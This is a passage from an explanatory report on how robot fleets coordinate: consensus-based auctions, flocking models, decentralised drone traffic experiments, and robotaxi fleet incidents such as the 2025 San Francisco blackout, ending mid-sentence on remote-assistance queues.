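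The best-known method of this kind is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. It alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each robot builds a bundle of parcels it plans to deliver, listed in the order it added them. Its bid for each parcel is the amount its total score would rise if it inserted that stop at the best point in its route. The robot skips any parcel for which it has recorded a higher bid, adds the remaining parcel that would raise its score the most, and repeats this until the bundle is full or no parcel is worth a bid.

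In the second phase, each robot sends its neighbours three lists: the highest bid it has on record for each parcel, the robot that made that bid, and the time of its latest information from each robot. The receiver replaces lower bids with higher ones. It needs the times because robots sometimes withdraw bids. If a robot bid 10 for a parcel and then withdrew the bid, neighbours that kept only the highest bid would still have 10 on record, and no robot could win the parcel with a bid of 9.

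When a robot is outbid on a parcel, it drops that parcel and every parcel it added afterwards. It calculated its bids on the later parcels for a route that included the lost stop, so those bids may now be wrong. It keeps the parcels it added earlier, and the first phase begins again.

### Three robots and four parcels

Suppose the same three robots, still in a line, have to divide four parcels, with room for two each. The scores reflect how soon each robot could deliver each parcel if it went there first:

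| | Parcel 1 | Parcel 2 | Parcel 3 | Parcel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Robot B | 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Robot C | 16 | 7 | 11 | 10 |

A robot's second parcel scores 3 points less because it has to wait. The bundles then develop as follows, with bids in brackets:

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bids | 1 (14), 2 (9) | 2 (10), 3 (3) | 1 (16), 3 (8) |
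| After round 1 | 1 (14) | 2 (10), 4 (1) | 1 (16), 3 (8) |
| After round 2 | 2 (12) | 2 (10), 4 (1) | 1 (16), 3 (8) |
| After round 3 | 2 (12) | 4 (4) | 1 (16), 3 (8) |

Robots A and C both bid for parcel 1, but they are out of range of each other. In round 1, A receives only B's bids and loses parcel 2. B receives C's bid of 8 for parcel 3, withdraws its own bid and bids for parcel 4, which no robot has claimed.

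C's bid of 16 for parcel 1 reaches A through B in round 2. A loses parcel 1, which leaves parcel 2 as its best first stop. A raises its bid for parcel 2 from 9 to 12, beating B's 10. B receives this bid in round 3 and drops parcel 2. It also drops parcel 4, which it had added after parcel 2, and then bids for parcel 4 again at the full 4 points. In round 4, the robots pass the last bids along the line, and nothing changes.

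The final total is 40 points. The best possible plan gives parcel 1 to A, parcel 2 to B and the other two to C, for 42 points. The auction doesn't find this plan because C wins parcel 1 with a high bid, which fills one of its two places. C then has room for only one of parcels 3 and 4, though it is by far the best robot for both.

### How long it takes and how good the result is

Choi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds:

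rounds ≤ *D* × min(number of parcels, number of robots × bundle limit)

*D* is the network's diameter, the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two robots. In the example, *D* is 2 and the smaller of 4 and 6 is 4, so the limit is eight rounds. The proof starts with the highest bid. No robot can beat it, and every robot has a record of it within *D* rounds, so the assignment of that parcel is then final. The highest bid among the remaining parcels needs at most another *D* rounds, and so on.

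The limit assumes synchronised rounds, a fixed and connected network, and scores with diminishing returns, meaning that a parcel never becomes more valuable because the robot has already taken others. Under the same conditions, the robots reach the same plan as a central program that repeatedly awards the highest remaining bid, so someone who saw only the final deliveries could not tell the two apart. The difference would show if C broke down and lost its parcels. A dispatcher could redirect A and B at the same moment, while in the bidding fleet the news would reach B first and A a round later.

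The second guarantee is that the total score is at least half of the best possible total, provided that returns diminish as a robot takes on more parcels, scores are not negative, and the robots' information is accurate. Roughly, each award rules out at most two assignments in the best plan: the one for that parcel, and the one that would have filled the same slot in the winner's load. Neither can have been worth more than the winning bid, or the auction would have made that assignment first.

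Results can come close to the limit. Suppose two robots have room for one parcel each. The first scores 10 for parcel 1 and 9 for parcel 2, while the second scores 9 for parcel 1 and 0 for parcel 2. The auction gives parcel 1 to the first robot, for a total of 10, but swapping the parcels would score 18.

The guarantee also applies only to the sum of the scores, as *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) specifies. A plan with a good total can still leave one robot with a very long round, so the guarantee does not cover a company that wants its last customer served as early as possible.

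Diminishing returns is the most doubtful assumption for deliveries. It holds when scores depend on arrival times, which suits hot food, because an extra stop can only delay the others, but it fails when scores depend on distance. If two parcels are for the same block of flats, the first may add a mile of driving and the second almost none, so taking the first makes the second more valuable. Robots with such scores may outbid each other without end. A known fix is to cap each new bid at the lowest bid already in the bundle. The bidding then stops, but the bids no longer reflect what the parcels are worth to each robot, and the half-value guarantee no longer applies to the real scores.

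### Comparisons with a dispatcher and with no coordination

The guarantees don't cover typical performance, for which simulations are the main evidence. *Distributed Online Rollout for Multivehicle Routing in Unmapped Environments* (Weber, Giriyan and colleagues, 2024) separates the benefit of sharing information from the benefit of planning together. Its simulated robots started without a map and had to visit tasks scattered over grids of up to 80 by 80 squares, with a fifth of the squares blocked. Each robot could sense and communicate only within a fixed number of steps.

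Robots near a task form a temporary cluster and choose a leader by comparing identity numbers. The leader merges the members' maps, plans a route for each member and sends the routes out. The cluster dissolves once the members have driven their routes. Robots outside any cluster wander at random until they find a task.

The leader plans with a technique called rollout. For one robot at a time, it tries each possible next move, simulates the rest of the job with every robot heading for its nearest task, and chooses the move with the lowest total cost. It keeps that move fixed while planning for the next robot. Ten robots that can each step in four directions or stay put have nearly ten million combinations of moves, but planning for one robot at a time requires only 50 comparisons per step.

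The baseline used the same clusters and merged maps, but each robot went to its nearest task. In roughly 50,000 simulations, planning together cut the number of moves by about half when robots could sense 8 to 12 steps away, but it didn't help when their range was below about four steps. Robots that only share a map therefore miss much of the benefit, because two of them can still set off for the same task.

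The clusters needed about three times as many moves as a central planner using the same technique, but far less computation. The robots presumably made some of the extra moves while searching for tasks. A delivery fleet with a list of addresses doesn't have to search, so it would probably need fewer extra moves. The method is also more centralized than its name suggests, since each leader briefly acts as a dispatcher.

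In Bird's older simulations, which compared ways of choosing routes and did not involve bidding for tasks, the benefit of messages between robots depended on the site. In a container terminal with 500 robots, robots that did not communicate had an effective usage rate of 80 per cent, almost 12 points below those that coordinated by messages. Central control did only about one point better than messages. Messages made almost no difference in the warehouse, but they gave the best result of all on the most sparsely connected layout with a bottleneck.

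Radio capacity also limited fleet size. Bird projected that a channel of one megabit per second would be full at about 1,100 robots under central control, 1,400 with robot-to-robot messages, and 2,500 or more with a mixture of the two. Modern networks carry far more data, so the ranking of the three methods matters more than the exact numbers.

Newer work mostly compares decentralised methods with one another. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, ran 112,500 simulations of four robots visiting ten targets, using six methods and 25 levels and types of message loss. One method was a version of CBBA for robots that do not work in synchronised rounds. The benchmark ranks the methods but does not measure how much performance is lost by decentralising, because it has no central dispatcher to compare them with.

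The best method depended on whether the goal was to minimize the longest route taken by any robot or the team's total travel. Averaged over all conditions with message loss, a genetic algorithm, in which each robot repeatedly recombines and mutates complete plans for the team, kept the longest route shortest, at 24.49 steps. A matching method, in which each robot calculates the best assignment for the whole team, came close behind at 24.78. A method that combines predictions of other robots' plans with exchanged claims had the lowest total travel, at 66.95 steps, slightly below the genetic algorithm's 67.22.

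These differences are small compared with the differences in computing time. When every message arrived, the matching method took a median of 4.88 milliseconds to work out a ten-target plan, while the genetic algorithm took 1.346 seconds. On a cheap onboard computer, that gap could easily matter more than a difference of a fraction of a step.

The matching method is also awkward for an investigator because its robots send no bids or assignments. They share only their current state, such as their positions and the targets they have finished. If all the robots have the same data, each solves the same problem, gets the same answer, and carries out its own part. Someone who searched the logs for a negotiation would find only position reports, even though every robot's choice would depend on the others' positions. An intervention test that blocked one robot's reports would show this dependence,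 because the other robots' plans would change.

### Split networks and lost messages

The proofs assume that messages arrive, but buildings along the streets often block them. If the link between B and C fails before the averaging starts, A and B settle at 4.5 and C stays at 12. In the parcel example, the same failure splits the auction in two. A takes parcel 1 and B takes parcels 2 and 3, while C also takes parcels 1 and 3. As a result, two robots head for parcel 1, two head for parcel 3, and none heads for parcel 4.

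Robots can agree even if the links between them come and go, as long as the links that appear over each stretch of time connect the whole group. Agreement then takes longer, and a restaurant with food ready may not be able to wait. A company can instead connect every robot through the mobile network, which prevents most splits in the group but makes the whole fleet depend on one provider.

Lost messages do subtler damage, because the robots can still agree but on the wrong average. Suppose C's first message to B goes missing in the averaging example, while all the others arrive. B then falls to 5 when it should have risen to 7. A and C still move to 4 and 10, so the total drops from 21 to 19. If every later message arrives, the robots all settle on 6⅓ instead of the correct average, 7. They can prevent this by changing their numbers only after both sides have confirmed an exchange, but this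 requires more messages and slows each round.

In an auction, lost messages cause duplicate work. Lott and Honary's robots cross a target off their lists when they reach it or receive a report that another robot is there. If that report is lost, a second robot makes an unnecessary trip to the same target. Outside the benchmark, lost messages might also cause collisions, but the benchmark rules this out because warnings about a robot's next move always arrive.

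Lott and Honary also tested whether five of the methods could settle on a complete plan before any robot moved. As communication worsened, the CBBA version and the genetic algorithm were among those that became less reliable. The matching method stayed stable in every condition, but its test was easy because its robots started with identical data and needed no messages. Even with perfect communication, in 32 of 100 ten-target layouts at least one of the five methods failed to produce a stable plan.

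One remedy for lost messages is for robots to claim fewer tasks at a time. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) tested different bundle lengths. For the asynchronous version of CBBA, total travel was lowest with bundles of 12 tasks when every message arrived, but with bundles of two when some were lost. Keeping the longer bundles under message loss increased total travel by 14.4 per cent and the longest route by 30 per cent. This is probably because many claims in a long bundle depend on earlier ones, so one missed bid can disrupt more of the plan. When the network is working well, however, robots using short bundles lose the savings from planning ahead.

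Sending fewer messages can also help, because heavy traffic itself causes messages to be lost. With 100 robots and 500 parcels, the three lists in a full CBBA message contain 1,100 entries. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies this traffic as a possible bottleneck in large fleets and describes one response, dividing robots into geographical clusters that bid separately. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), Sao, Ho and colleagues had robots transmit in response to events instead of continuously. This cut messages by up to 52 per cent in simulations and preserved the original guarantees. However, a robot's silence is then harder to interpret, because it can mean either that nothing has changed or that a link has failed. Robots need to send occasional check messages to tell the two apart, which reduces the saving.

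### Old news and false bids

Messages can also arrive too late. In the version of the averaging rule where values change continuously, Olfati-Saber and Murray showed that a fixed delay τ on every link is harmless only if:

τ < π ÷ (2λₙ)

Here λₙ is the largest of the numbers calculated from the map of links in the same way as λ₂. For the three robots in a line it is 3, so the longest tolerable delay is about half a time unit. With a longer delay, the robots keep correcting for differences that no longer exist, and their values swing further and further apart. Adding neighbours tends to raise λₙ, so the dense networks that agree fastest also tolerate the least delay.

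Outdated information is a particular problem in gossip protocols, in which each machine regularly passes the information it has to a few others picked at random. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) proposes using them for groups of AI agents but reports no experiments. If every robot that has an update sends it to one other robot per round, the number of robots with the update can at most double each round, so it needs at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 robots. It usually needs more, because some messages go to robots that already have the update. But gossip protocols don't depend on any single robot or link, and new robots can join without registering anywhere.

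The same repetition keeps outdated reports in circulation, so the warning about the scooter on Mill Street could still spread after the street is clear. Robots can delete each report after a set period, but a short period also removes warnings that are still true.

False information is harder to deal with because the algorithm may appear to work perfectly. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that if one robot never changes its value, the others end up agreeing with it. If C's sensor were stuck at 12, A and B would therefore also settle on 12. If two such robots have different values, the group never agrees.

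The auction also looks orderly when a robot submits a false bid. If B reports a score of 20 for parcel 1, when its true score is 5, B wins the parcel. C then takes parcels 3 and 4, and A takes parcel 2. No two robots claim the same parcel, but the total of the true scores falls from 40 to 35. Such a bid would probably come from a fault if the fleet had one owner, but it could be deliberate if B belonged to a rival company that earned a fee for each delivery.

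For averages, the standard defence is to ignore the most extreme values that neighbours report. To withstand one false source, each robot then needs at least three neighbours, which rules out the robots in a line, and the group no longer agrees on the exact average. Habiba and Khan suggest digital signatures and confirmation by several peers, and they describe secure gossip as an open research problem. A signature proves that B made the bid of 20 and that nobody altered it on the way, but B can still sign a false bid. To check the bid, other robots would have to repeat B's calculation using its position, load and scoring rule, which rival companies may refuse to share. An auditor with access to both companies' records could check afterwards by comparing each signed bid with the robot's position at the time and how long the delivery took.

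## Drone swarms that manage their own traffic

Robots that have divided up their parcels still have to reach the addresses without hitting each other. The drone companies near Dallas prevent conflicts by declaring their flights before take-off. Researchers at Eötvös University in Budapest have developed another method, in which each drone broadcasts its position and velocity several times a second and steers using the broadcasts it receives from nearby drones. In their largest outdoor test, 100 drones flew to separate destinations above the same small field without a dispatcher or shared register.

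The drones' control rules derive from a model of flocking in which animals start moving together once their density rises above a threshold or noise falls below one.

### The Vicsek model

Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues introduced the model in 1995 in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*. It consists of points that move across a square at constant speed. At each step, every particle updates its heading by one rule and then moves a fixed distance in the new direction:

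new heading = average heading of all particles within distance *r*, itself included + random turn

The random turn is equally likely to take any value between −η/2 and η/2, so η sets the amount of noise. A particle heading at 20 degrees, with neighbours at 50 and 80 degrees, turns to 50 degrees plus the random turn. The model averages headings as arrows, so 350 and 10 degrees give due north rather than due south. The rule resembles the averaging robots use to agree on a number, except that each particle's neighbours change as it moves and new errors enter at every step.

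To measure how far the group moves as one, Vicsek and colleagues add up all the velocities and compare the result with the largest possible sum:

*v*ₐ = length of (**v**₁ + **v**₂ + … + **v**ₙ) ÷ (*n* × *v*)

Here *n* is the number of particles and *v* is their speed. The score is 1 if they all move the same way and close to 0 if they move in random directions. Three drones flying north and one flying east score √(3² + 1²) ÷ 4, or 0.79. Small groups rarely score exactly 0. Ten drones with unrelated headings would average about 0.28.

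Density matters because it determines how many neighbours each particle averages over. In two of the simulations, 300 particles made random turns of at most 3 degrees either way. In a large square, where a particle had one or two others in range on average, the particles formed small groups that moved in different directions. In a square with 1/25 of the area, where a particle had nearly 40 others in range, all 300 came to move in the same direction, although the rule favours no particular direction.

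Noise has the opposite effect. At about four particles per square of side *r*, common motion disappears when η reaches about 2.9, which means random turns of up to 83 degrees. (The paper gives this density as 0.4, but its listed particle numbers and box sizes work out to 4.) A group can therefore hold a common course even when each member steers very badly. Just below the threshold, the score grows roughly as (2.9 − η)^0.45. At ten times the distance below the threshold, the score is only 2.8 times as high, so much of the change happens near the threshold.

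Physicists still disagree about whether the score also jumps at the threshold. Vicsek and colleagues found a continuous change, and *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009), a review of the debate, reports that the change stayed continuous with as many as 131,044 slow-moving particles. *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) reports that later work found a jump, more like vapour condensing into liquid, with hysteresis, meaning that order, once formed, survives at noise levels that would have prevented it from forming. *Mechanism of the Nonequilibrium Phase Transition in Self-Propelled Particles with Alignment* (Yan, 2024) still describes the nature of the transition as a challenge.

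With hysteresis, two identical fleets in the same wind could behave differently because one had been flying in formation earlier. But with only a few dozen drones, an observer probably couldn't distinguish a jump from a steep climb, and other rules have no sharp threshold. Jond (2025), in *A Minimal Model for Emergent Collective Behaviors in Autonomous Robotic Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated robots that shift gradually between an ordered flock and a loose swarm as two settings change. Jond also points out that Vicsek's rule does nothing to prevent collisions, which is the main obstacle to using it in real aircraft.

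### From ten drones to a hundred

The Budapest group's *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2013) added to the model a repulsion that pushes drones apart when they come closer than a set distance. It also replaced the copied heading with "friction", which reduces the difference in velocity between neighbours. The simulator included real hardware defects such as GPS errors, short radio range, slow response and late messages. Nine quadcopters then flew by these rules for 20 minutes over a field near Budapest.

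A year later, *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2014) presented a group of up to ten drones as the first decentralised flock of multicopters to fly stably outdoors. *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2018) described a flock of 30 with twice the top speed. By then the rules had 11 adjustable settings, too many to tune by hand, so an evolutionary algorithm on a supercomputer tried 15,000 combinations in each run and scored them by how well a simulated flock of 100 drones behaved as a whole. The real drones flew without central control, but the researchers had already selected settings that produced orderly group motion.

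In a flock, all the drones go the same way. Delivery drones have separate destinations, and their paths cross. Balázs and Vásárhelyi (2018), in *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones*, adapted the flocking rules to such traffic, including a package-delivery scenario, and flew 30 drones. Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, then flew 100, using a fleet from CollMot Robotics, a company that three of the five authors list as an affiliation. The real flights compare as follows:

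| | Flock, 2014 | Flock, 2018 | Traffic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | up to 10 | 30 | 100 (97 flight logs recovered) |
| Cruising speed | 2–4 m/s | 4–8 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Data broadcast | identity, position, velocity, tilt, status | position, velocity | identity, position, velocity, destination, status |
| Radio range | 50–100 m | weaker beyond about 80 m | weaker beyond about 80 m |
| Delay | about 0.4 s, with occasional outages of seconds | possible outages of about 1 s | not given; 10 messages a second |
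| Closest approach | not given | about 5 m | 1.5 m |
| Collisions | none reported | none | none |

All the larger numbers come from simulations, which covered flocks of up to 1,000 drones, speeds of up to 32 metres per second, and traffic of up to 5,000 drones.

### How the traffic rule works

In the 100-drone flight, each drone received a random destination on the edge of a circle with a radius of 125 metres, and a new destination each time it arrived. The drones flew in two layers, 14 metres apart.

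Each drone started with a velocity straight towards its destination, then checked for conflicts with its neighbours. A conflict existed if the drone was moving towards a neighbour, was on course to pass too close to it, and was closing too fast to brake safely. The drone resolved the most urgent conflict by choosing a new velocity that was as near as possible to the old one, was no faster, and kept it passing the neighbour on the same side. It repeated the check until no conflicts remained.

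Repulsion and friction handled whatever this planning missed. Friction made each drone match velocity only with neighbours that posed a danger, because matching every neighbour would have carried it away from its destination.

Balázs and colleagues consider the destination the most important information the drones broadcast, because without it a drone cannot predict its neighbours' movements well enough. Destinations, like the flight plans near Dallas, would also show rivals where a company's customers are.

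The drones advanced towards their destinations at an average of 3.57 metres per second. The average direct trip was 159 metres, so it took about 45 seconds, compared with 27 at full speed. By the paper's formula, that gives about 2.2 arrivals per second for the 97 logged drones. A simulation with the same settings predicted 3.52 metres per second, which is a good reason to take the group's simulations of traffic flow seriously.

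The flight provides weaker evidence about safety. The drones came within 3 metres of each other a few times, and Balázs and colleagues advise anyone who repeats the experiment to use a larger avoidance distance. The published statistics cover 400 seconds of flight over an open field, far too little to estimate how often such drones would crash over years of deliveries.

Their simulations also show how much crowding the rule can handle. With 100 drones at 8 metres per second, arrivals peaked at 1.96 per second in a square 275 metres wide, about twice the rate under the 2018 rules. In a smaller square the drones spent more time avoiding each other, and in a larger one they had further to fly. The typical spacing at the peak was 275 ÷ √100, or 27.5 metres. This is almost exactly the distance in which two drones flying head-on can stop, if each reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per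 second squared:

2 × (8 × 1 + 8² ÷ (2 × 6)) ≈ 26.7 metres

If the best spacing always follows the stopping distance, faster communication would let more drones fly in the same area. Cutting the delay to 0.4 seconds would reduce the stopping distance to about 17 metres, allowing roughly 2.4 times as many drones. This is an extrapolation, since the paper makes the comparison at only one delay.

At the peak, the rule reduced close encounters to about 1/2,500 of the number expected if the drones had ignored each other. When the number of drones rose 50-fold, from 100 to 5,000 at the same density, average speed hardly changed, but close encounters rose about 270-fold, so each drone's risk was more than five times as high.

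The rule also depends on everyone following it. In one set of simulations, priority drones planned for a distance of about 5 metres, while the others planned for 12. The priority drones flew straighter, and the others made the detours. A company that quietly programmed the shorter distance into its drones would gain the same advantage over rivals that kept to 12 metres. Flight tracks could reveal this, because that company's drones would hardly ever be the ones to turn aside.

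### Oscillations, jams and lanes

Delay causes the worst unwanted pattern by making drones overcorrect, just as it does robots that average their numbers. Two drones that hover too close together near a shared target back away too far, the pull of the target brings them together again, and the cycle repeats. In the 2013 simulations, longer delays and stronger repulsion made these oscillations worse. More friction damped them, but too much left the drones stuck where they had started.

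Random noise also reduced the oscillations of real hovering drones by keeping them from moving in sync, although noise destroys order in the Vicsek model.

Radio delay is only part of the lag. In the 2014 flights, a drone took about 1.5 seconds in all to reach a new velocity. At 4 metres per second, it travels 6 metres in that time, which equals the smallest spacing the flock used. Vásárhelyi and colleagues compare the resulting oscillations to motorway jams that appear for no visible reason when drivers react about a second late. *Self-organized UAV Traffic in Realistic Environment* (Virágh, Nagy and colleagues, 2016) identified communication delay as the most destabilising of the environmental conditions simulated.

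The delay a fleet can tolerate depends on its speed. With a one-second delay, Vásárhelyi and colleagues found settings that kept simulated flocks flying at 4 to 8 metres per second mostly free of collisions. At 32 metres per second, the best settings still produced an average of 3.5 collisions in a ten-minute run with 100 drones. The collisions disappeared when the delay was under a second and the radio range was over 240 metres.

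Jams come from crowding, especially around shared destinations. Adding layers of airspace helped when one layer was full, but going from three layers to five helped less than going from one to three, because every trip still began and ended on the same level. A delivery network would probably become congested above a busy restaurant or depot long before the airspace between stops filled up. Large flocks have a similar problem at the edge of their area, where the drones in front turn back while those behind keep moving forward.

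Drones with the same destination could also block each other indefinitely. The Budapest rule makes a drone wait if another is closer to nearly the same destination, so queues form without anyone assigning places. Two drones that meet exactly head-on can also get stuck, because they follow the same rule and it doesn't favor left or right. In practice, small errors in their measured positions break the tie.

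Lanes form because the direction of the repulsion between two drones depends on their headings. When they fly in roughly the same direction, it separates them mainly along their line of travel, so one falls in behind the other. When they fly in opposite directions, it separates them sideways. Balázs and colleagues designed the repulsion this way partly to encourage lanes, although no map contains one.

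A clearer case came in 2018, when the flock of 30 drones flew in an empty square with virtual walls. The drones tended either to circle inside the walls or to fly back and forth along the diagonals, though none had instructions to do either. They had to keep moving, stay inside and match their neighbours, and a group that does all three in a closed space will tend to repeat its movements. Adding obstacles to the square broke up both patterns.

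### Six robots in a circle

Whether such circling deserves the word "emergent" is a matter of dispute. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, imagine an observer who sees six objects moving round a circle, evenly spaced and at the same speed. They describe four mechanisms that would produce exactly the same tracks:

- The objects are parts of one rigid body, like the ducks on a merry-go-round.
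- They are separate, but outside forces or fixed paths carry each one round, and none responds to another.
- Each robot turns one way when it detects another robot ahead and the opposite way when it doesn't.
- Each robot runs a program designed to form a circle and keep an even distance from its neighbours.

Vega and Nowzari find no emergence in the first case and only "nominal" emergence in the second. They class the third and fourth as "weak" emergence because the robots respond to each other. They call only the third a swarm, because the designers of the fourth wrote the circle into the program. An observer cannot tell from the tracks alone which label is right, so Vega and Nowzari conclude that the label depends on what the observer knows.

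This problem arose in the 2014 Budapest flights. In one test, the drones flew in a rotating ring because their instructions defined one. In another, nine drones confined to a ring-shaped area began to circle together, although their instructions were only to keep moving, keep apart and match velocities. An observer on the ground would have seen circling drones in both tests.

Other researchers reject the idea that emergence depends on the observer's knowledge. Some say it depends only on how finely and how widely the observer looks. Others say a group either has a new kind of property or does not, whether or not it surprises anyone. If emergence were a matter of surprise, a flock would stop being emergent as soon as someone explained it. Vega and Nowzari accept much of this objection and respond that a claim of emergence should always state what the observer knew.

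They are right that the label "emergent" is subjective, but the causes of the behaviour are not. Their definitions separate nominal from weak emergence by whether a robot's motion depends on the states of the others, which is a fact about the machines that an observer can discover. An investigator should therefore ask which vehicles respond to which others, and through what channel. Asking whether the fleet's behaviour is emergent adds little.

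Holding one of the six robots still would reveal much about why they move as they do. If they are parts of a rigid body, all six stop. If each follows its own fixed path, the other five carry on, at least until one runs into the stationary robot. Robots that react to whatever is ahead change course when the stationary one comes into view, and robots programmed to keep even distances rearrange themselves around it. The last two responses may look alike at first, and telling them apart could require inspecting the robots' code.

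The order score *v*ₐ is a poor substitute for such a test because it can mislead in both directions. When Virágh and colleagues cut the radio range in their simulations until the drones flew independently, the drones still moved in parallel because they all had the same target, so the score was high without any coordination. The 100 drones of 2023 responded to each other constantly, but their destinations lay all around a circle, so their velocities would largely have cancelled out and given a score near 0.

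For traffic, near misses are more informative. An investigator with flight tracks can shift each drone's track by a random amount of time and count the close encounters that result. If the real tracks contain far fewer, something kept the drones apart. That could still be a central planner or a timetable, so the next step is to stop one drone from broadcasting its destination and see whether its neighbours fly differently.

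That experiment could cause a crash in dense traffic. While developing the 2014 flock, the Budapest group flew each drone at a slightly different height to guard against control errors, and an investigator could do the same.

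## Robotaxi fleets that honked, circled and stalled together

The Budapest drones moved as a group because their designers wrote rules for how each drone should respond to its neighbours. Driverless taxis have no comparable rules, but they have also acted as a group. Parked cars in San Francisco set off each other's horns in 2024, and a blackout there in 2025 left hundreds of cars facing dark traffic lights. In 2026 about 100 stopped at once in Wuhan, and a stream of empty ones entered a dead-end street in Atlanta. Like the ten robots that avoided Mill Street, the cars could have been responding to one another, to a common cause or to a central instruction.

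These vehicles carry passengers, so the harm they did is a poor guide to the harm delivery fleets might do. A stopped taxi can close a traffic lane, while people can usually walk round a stopped sidewalk robot. The causes are more relevant to delivery, because delivery companies, like robotaxi companies, run identical driving software on many vehicles, store them close together and rely on a small remote staff.

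### Horns in a parking lot

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Wing's parent, Alphabet, rented a parking lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, where its cars waited and recharged between rides. The cars began honking there on 28 July 2024, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. People in the flats next door noticed it first. One of them, Randol White, told the Los Angeles Times that he had heard horns at all hours for two weeks and had asked Waymo for help but got no answer (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*).

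The cars honked because of a safety feature: to avoid low-speed collisions, a Waymo car sounds its horn when another vehicle reverses towards it. In heise's *Honking in parking lots at night*, a company spokesman said the feature worked well in the city, but Waymo had not expected it to trigger so often in its own lots. Cars there reversed into their spaces, and parked cars nearby honked at them. A resident quoted by Digital Trends said the noise got worse as more cars arrived, which fits this explanation, since a reversing car passes more parked cars when the lot is fuller.

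heise described the honking as chain reactions. By Waymo's account, however, the trigger was a reversing car and not the sound of a horn. One manoeuvre could therefore set off several horns, but those horns would not set off others. A true chain reaction would require cars to move because of the honking, for example by breaking off a manoeuvre and starting again, and nothing in Waymo's explanation suggests that they did.

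Of the four cases, this one most clearly shows vehicles responding to one another. Each parked car detected its neighbour's movement with its own sensors, so the channel was their physical surroundings. Shared software explains why all the cars reacted in the same way, but a car alone in the lot would not have honked. The feature would also have reacted to a car driven by a human, so the honking did not depend on a special link between Waymo's cars.

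The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reported that Waymo's first patch seemed to stop the honking inside the lot, but horns still woke the neighbours at night. Engineers updated the software at least twice, and the cars apparently fell silent about three weeks after the trouble began. The first update was also a rough intervention test that supports Waymo's explanation, since the honking in the lot seemed to stop after the company changed how the cars reacted there. A delivery depot could have the same problem if its robots sound an alarm whenever something comes close.

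### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car sends a confirmation request to remote assistance staff and waits for their answer before going.

Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At around 5 p.m., the cars' requests to staff rose well above normal, and the staff fell behind. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited for a response, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day,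 except where the power was still out.

The company counted 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and could not proceed without outside help, or almost two per car. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 cases according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

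The city identified 42 incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Callers to 311, the city's non-emergency line, reported 32 of them. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

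Experts who spoke to Axios suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff, since the blackout had also affected phone networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports Koopman's view, although the published figures can't rule out that some cars also lost their connection.

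All three kinds of cause were probably at work that evening. The dark lights were a common cause, because cars running the same software encountered the same unusual situation across the district. But they do not fully explain the delays, because the first lights had been dark since noon. By 5 p.m. far more cars were requesting confirmation at once, and each request could lengthen the wait for other cars. The staff's queue was therefore a channel between cars that had not messaged each other.

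The comparison between afternoon and evening is imperfect because by 5 p.m. the streets were more crowded and night had fallen. There was also trouble in the afternoon. At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.

The cars also affected each other physically. Mission Local's *Waymo halts service during massive S.F. blackout after causing traffic jams* (2025) described Waymos stuck one behind another in groups of two to five. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents involved several driverless vehicles.

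Finally, Waymo centrally instructed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped. Some of the reported cars may still have been waiting for an answer, while others may have parked badly on Waymo's orders. The time and place of each stop would help distinguish these cases, but Waymo keeps this information confidential. At a conference with the regulator in early January, it refused to give even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

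### How a queue of questions grows

A remote assistance team can fall far behind even when requests exceed its capacity only slightly. Suppose 20 agents each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening they receive 30 a minute and keep up easily. During a blackout, the rate rises to 50 for half an hour and then returns to 30. The queue grows by 10 cars a minute during the surge and shrinks by 10 a minute afterwards. A new request has to wait for:

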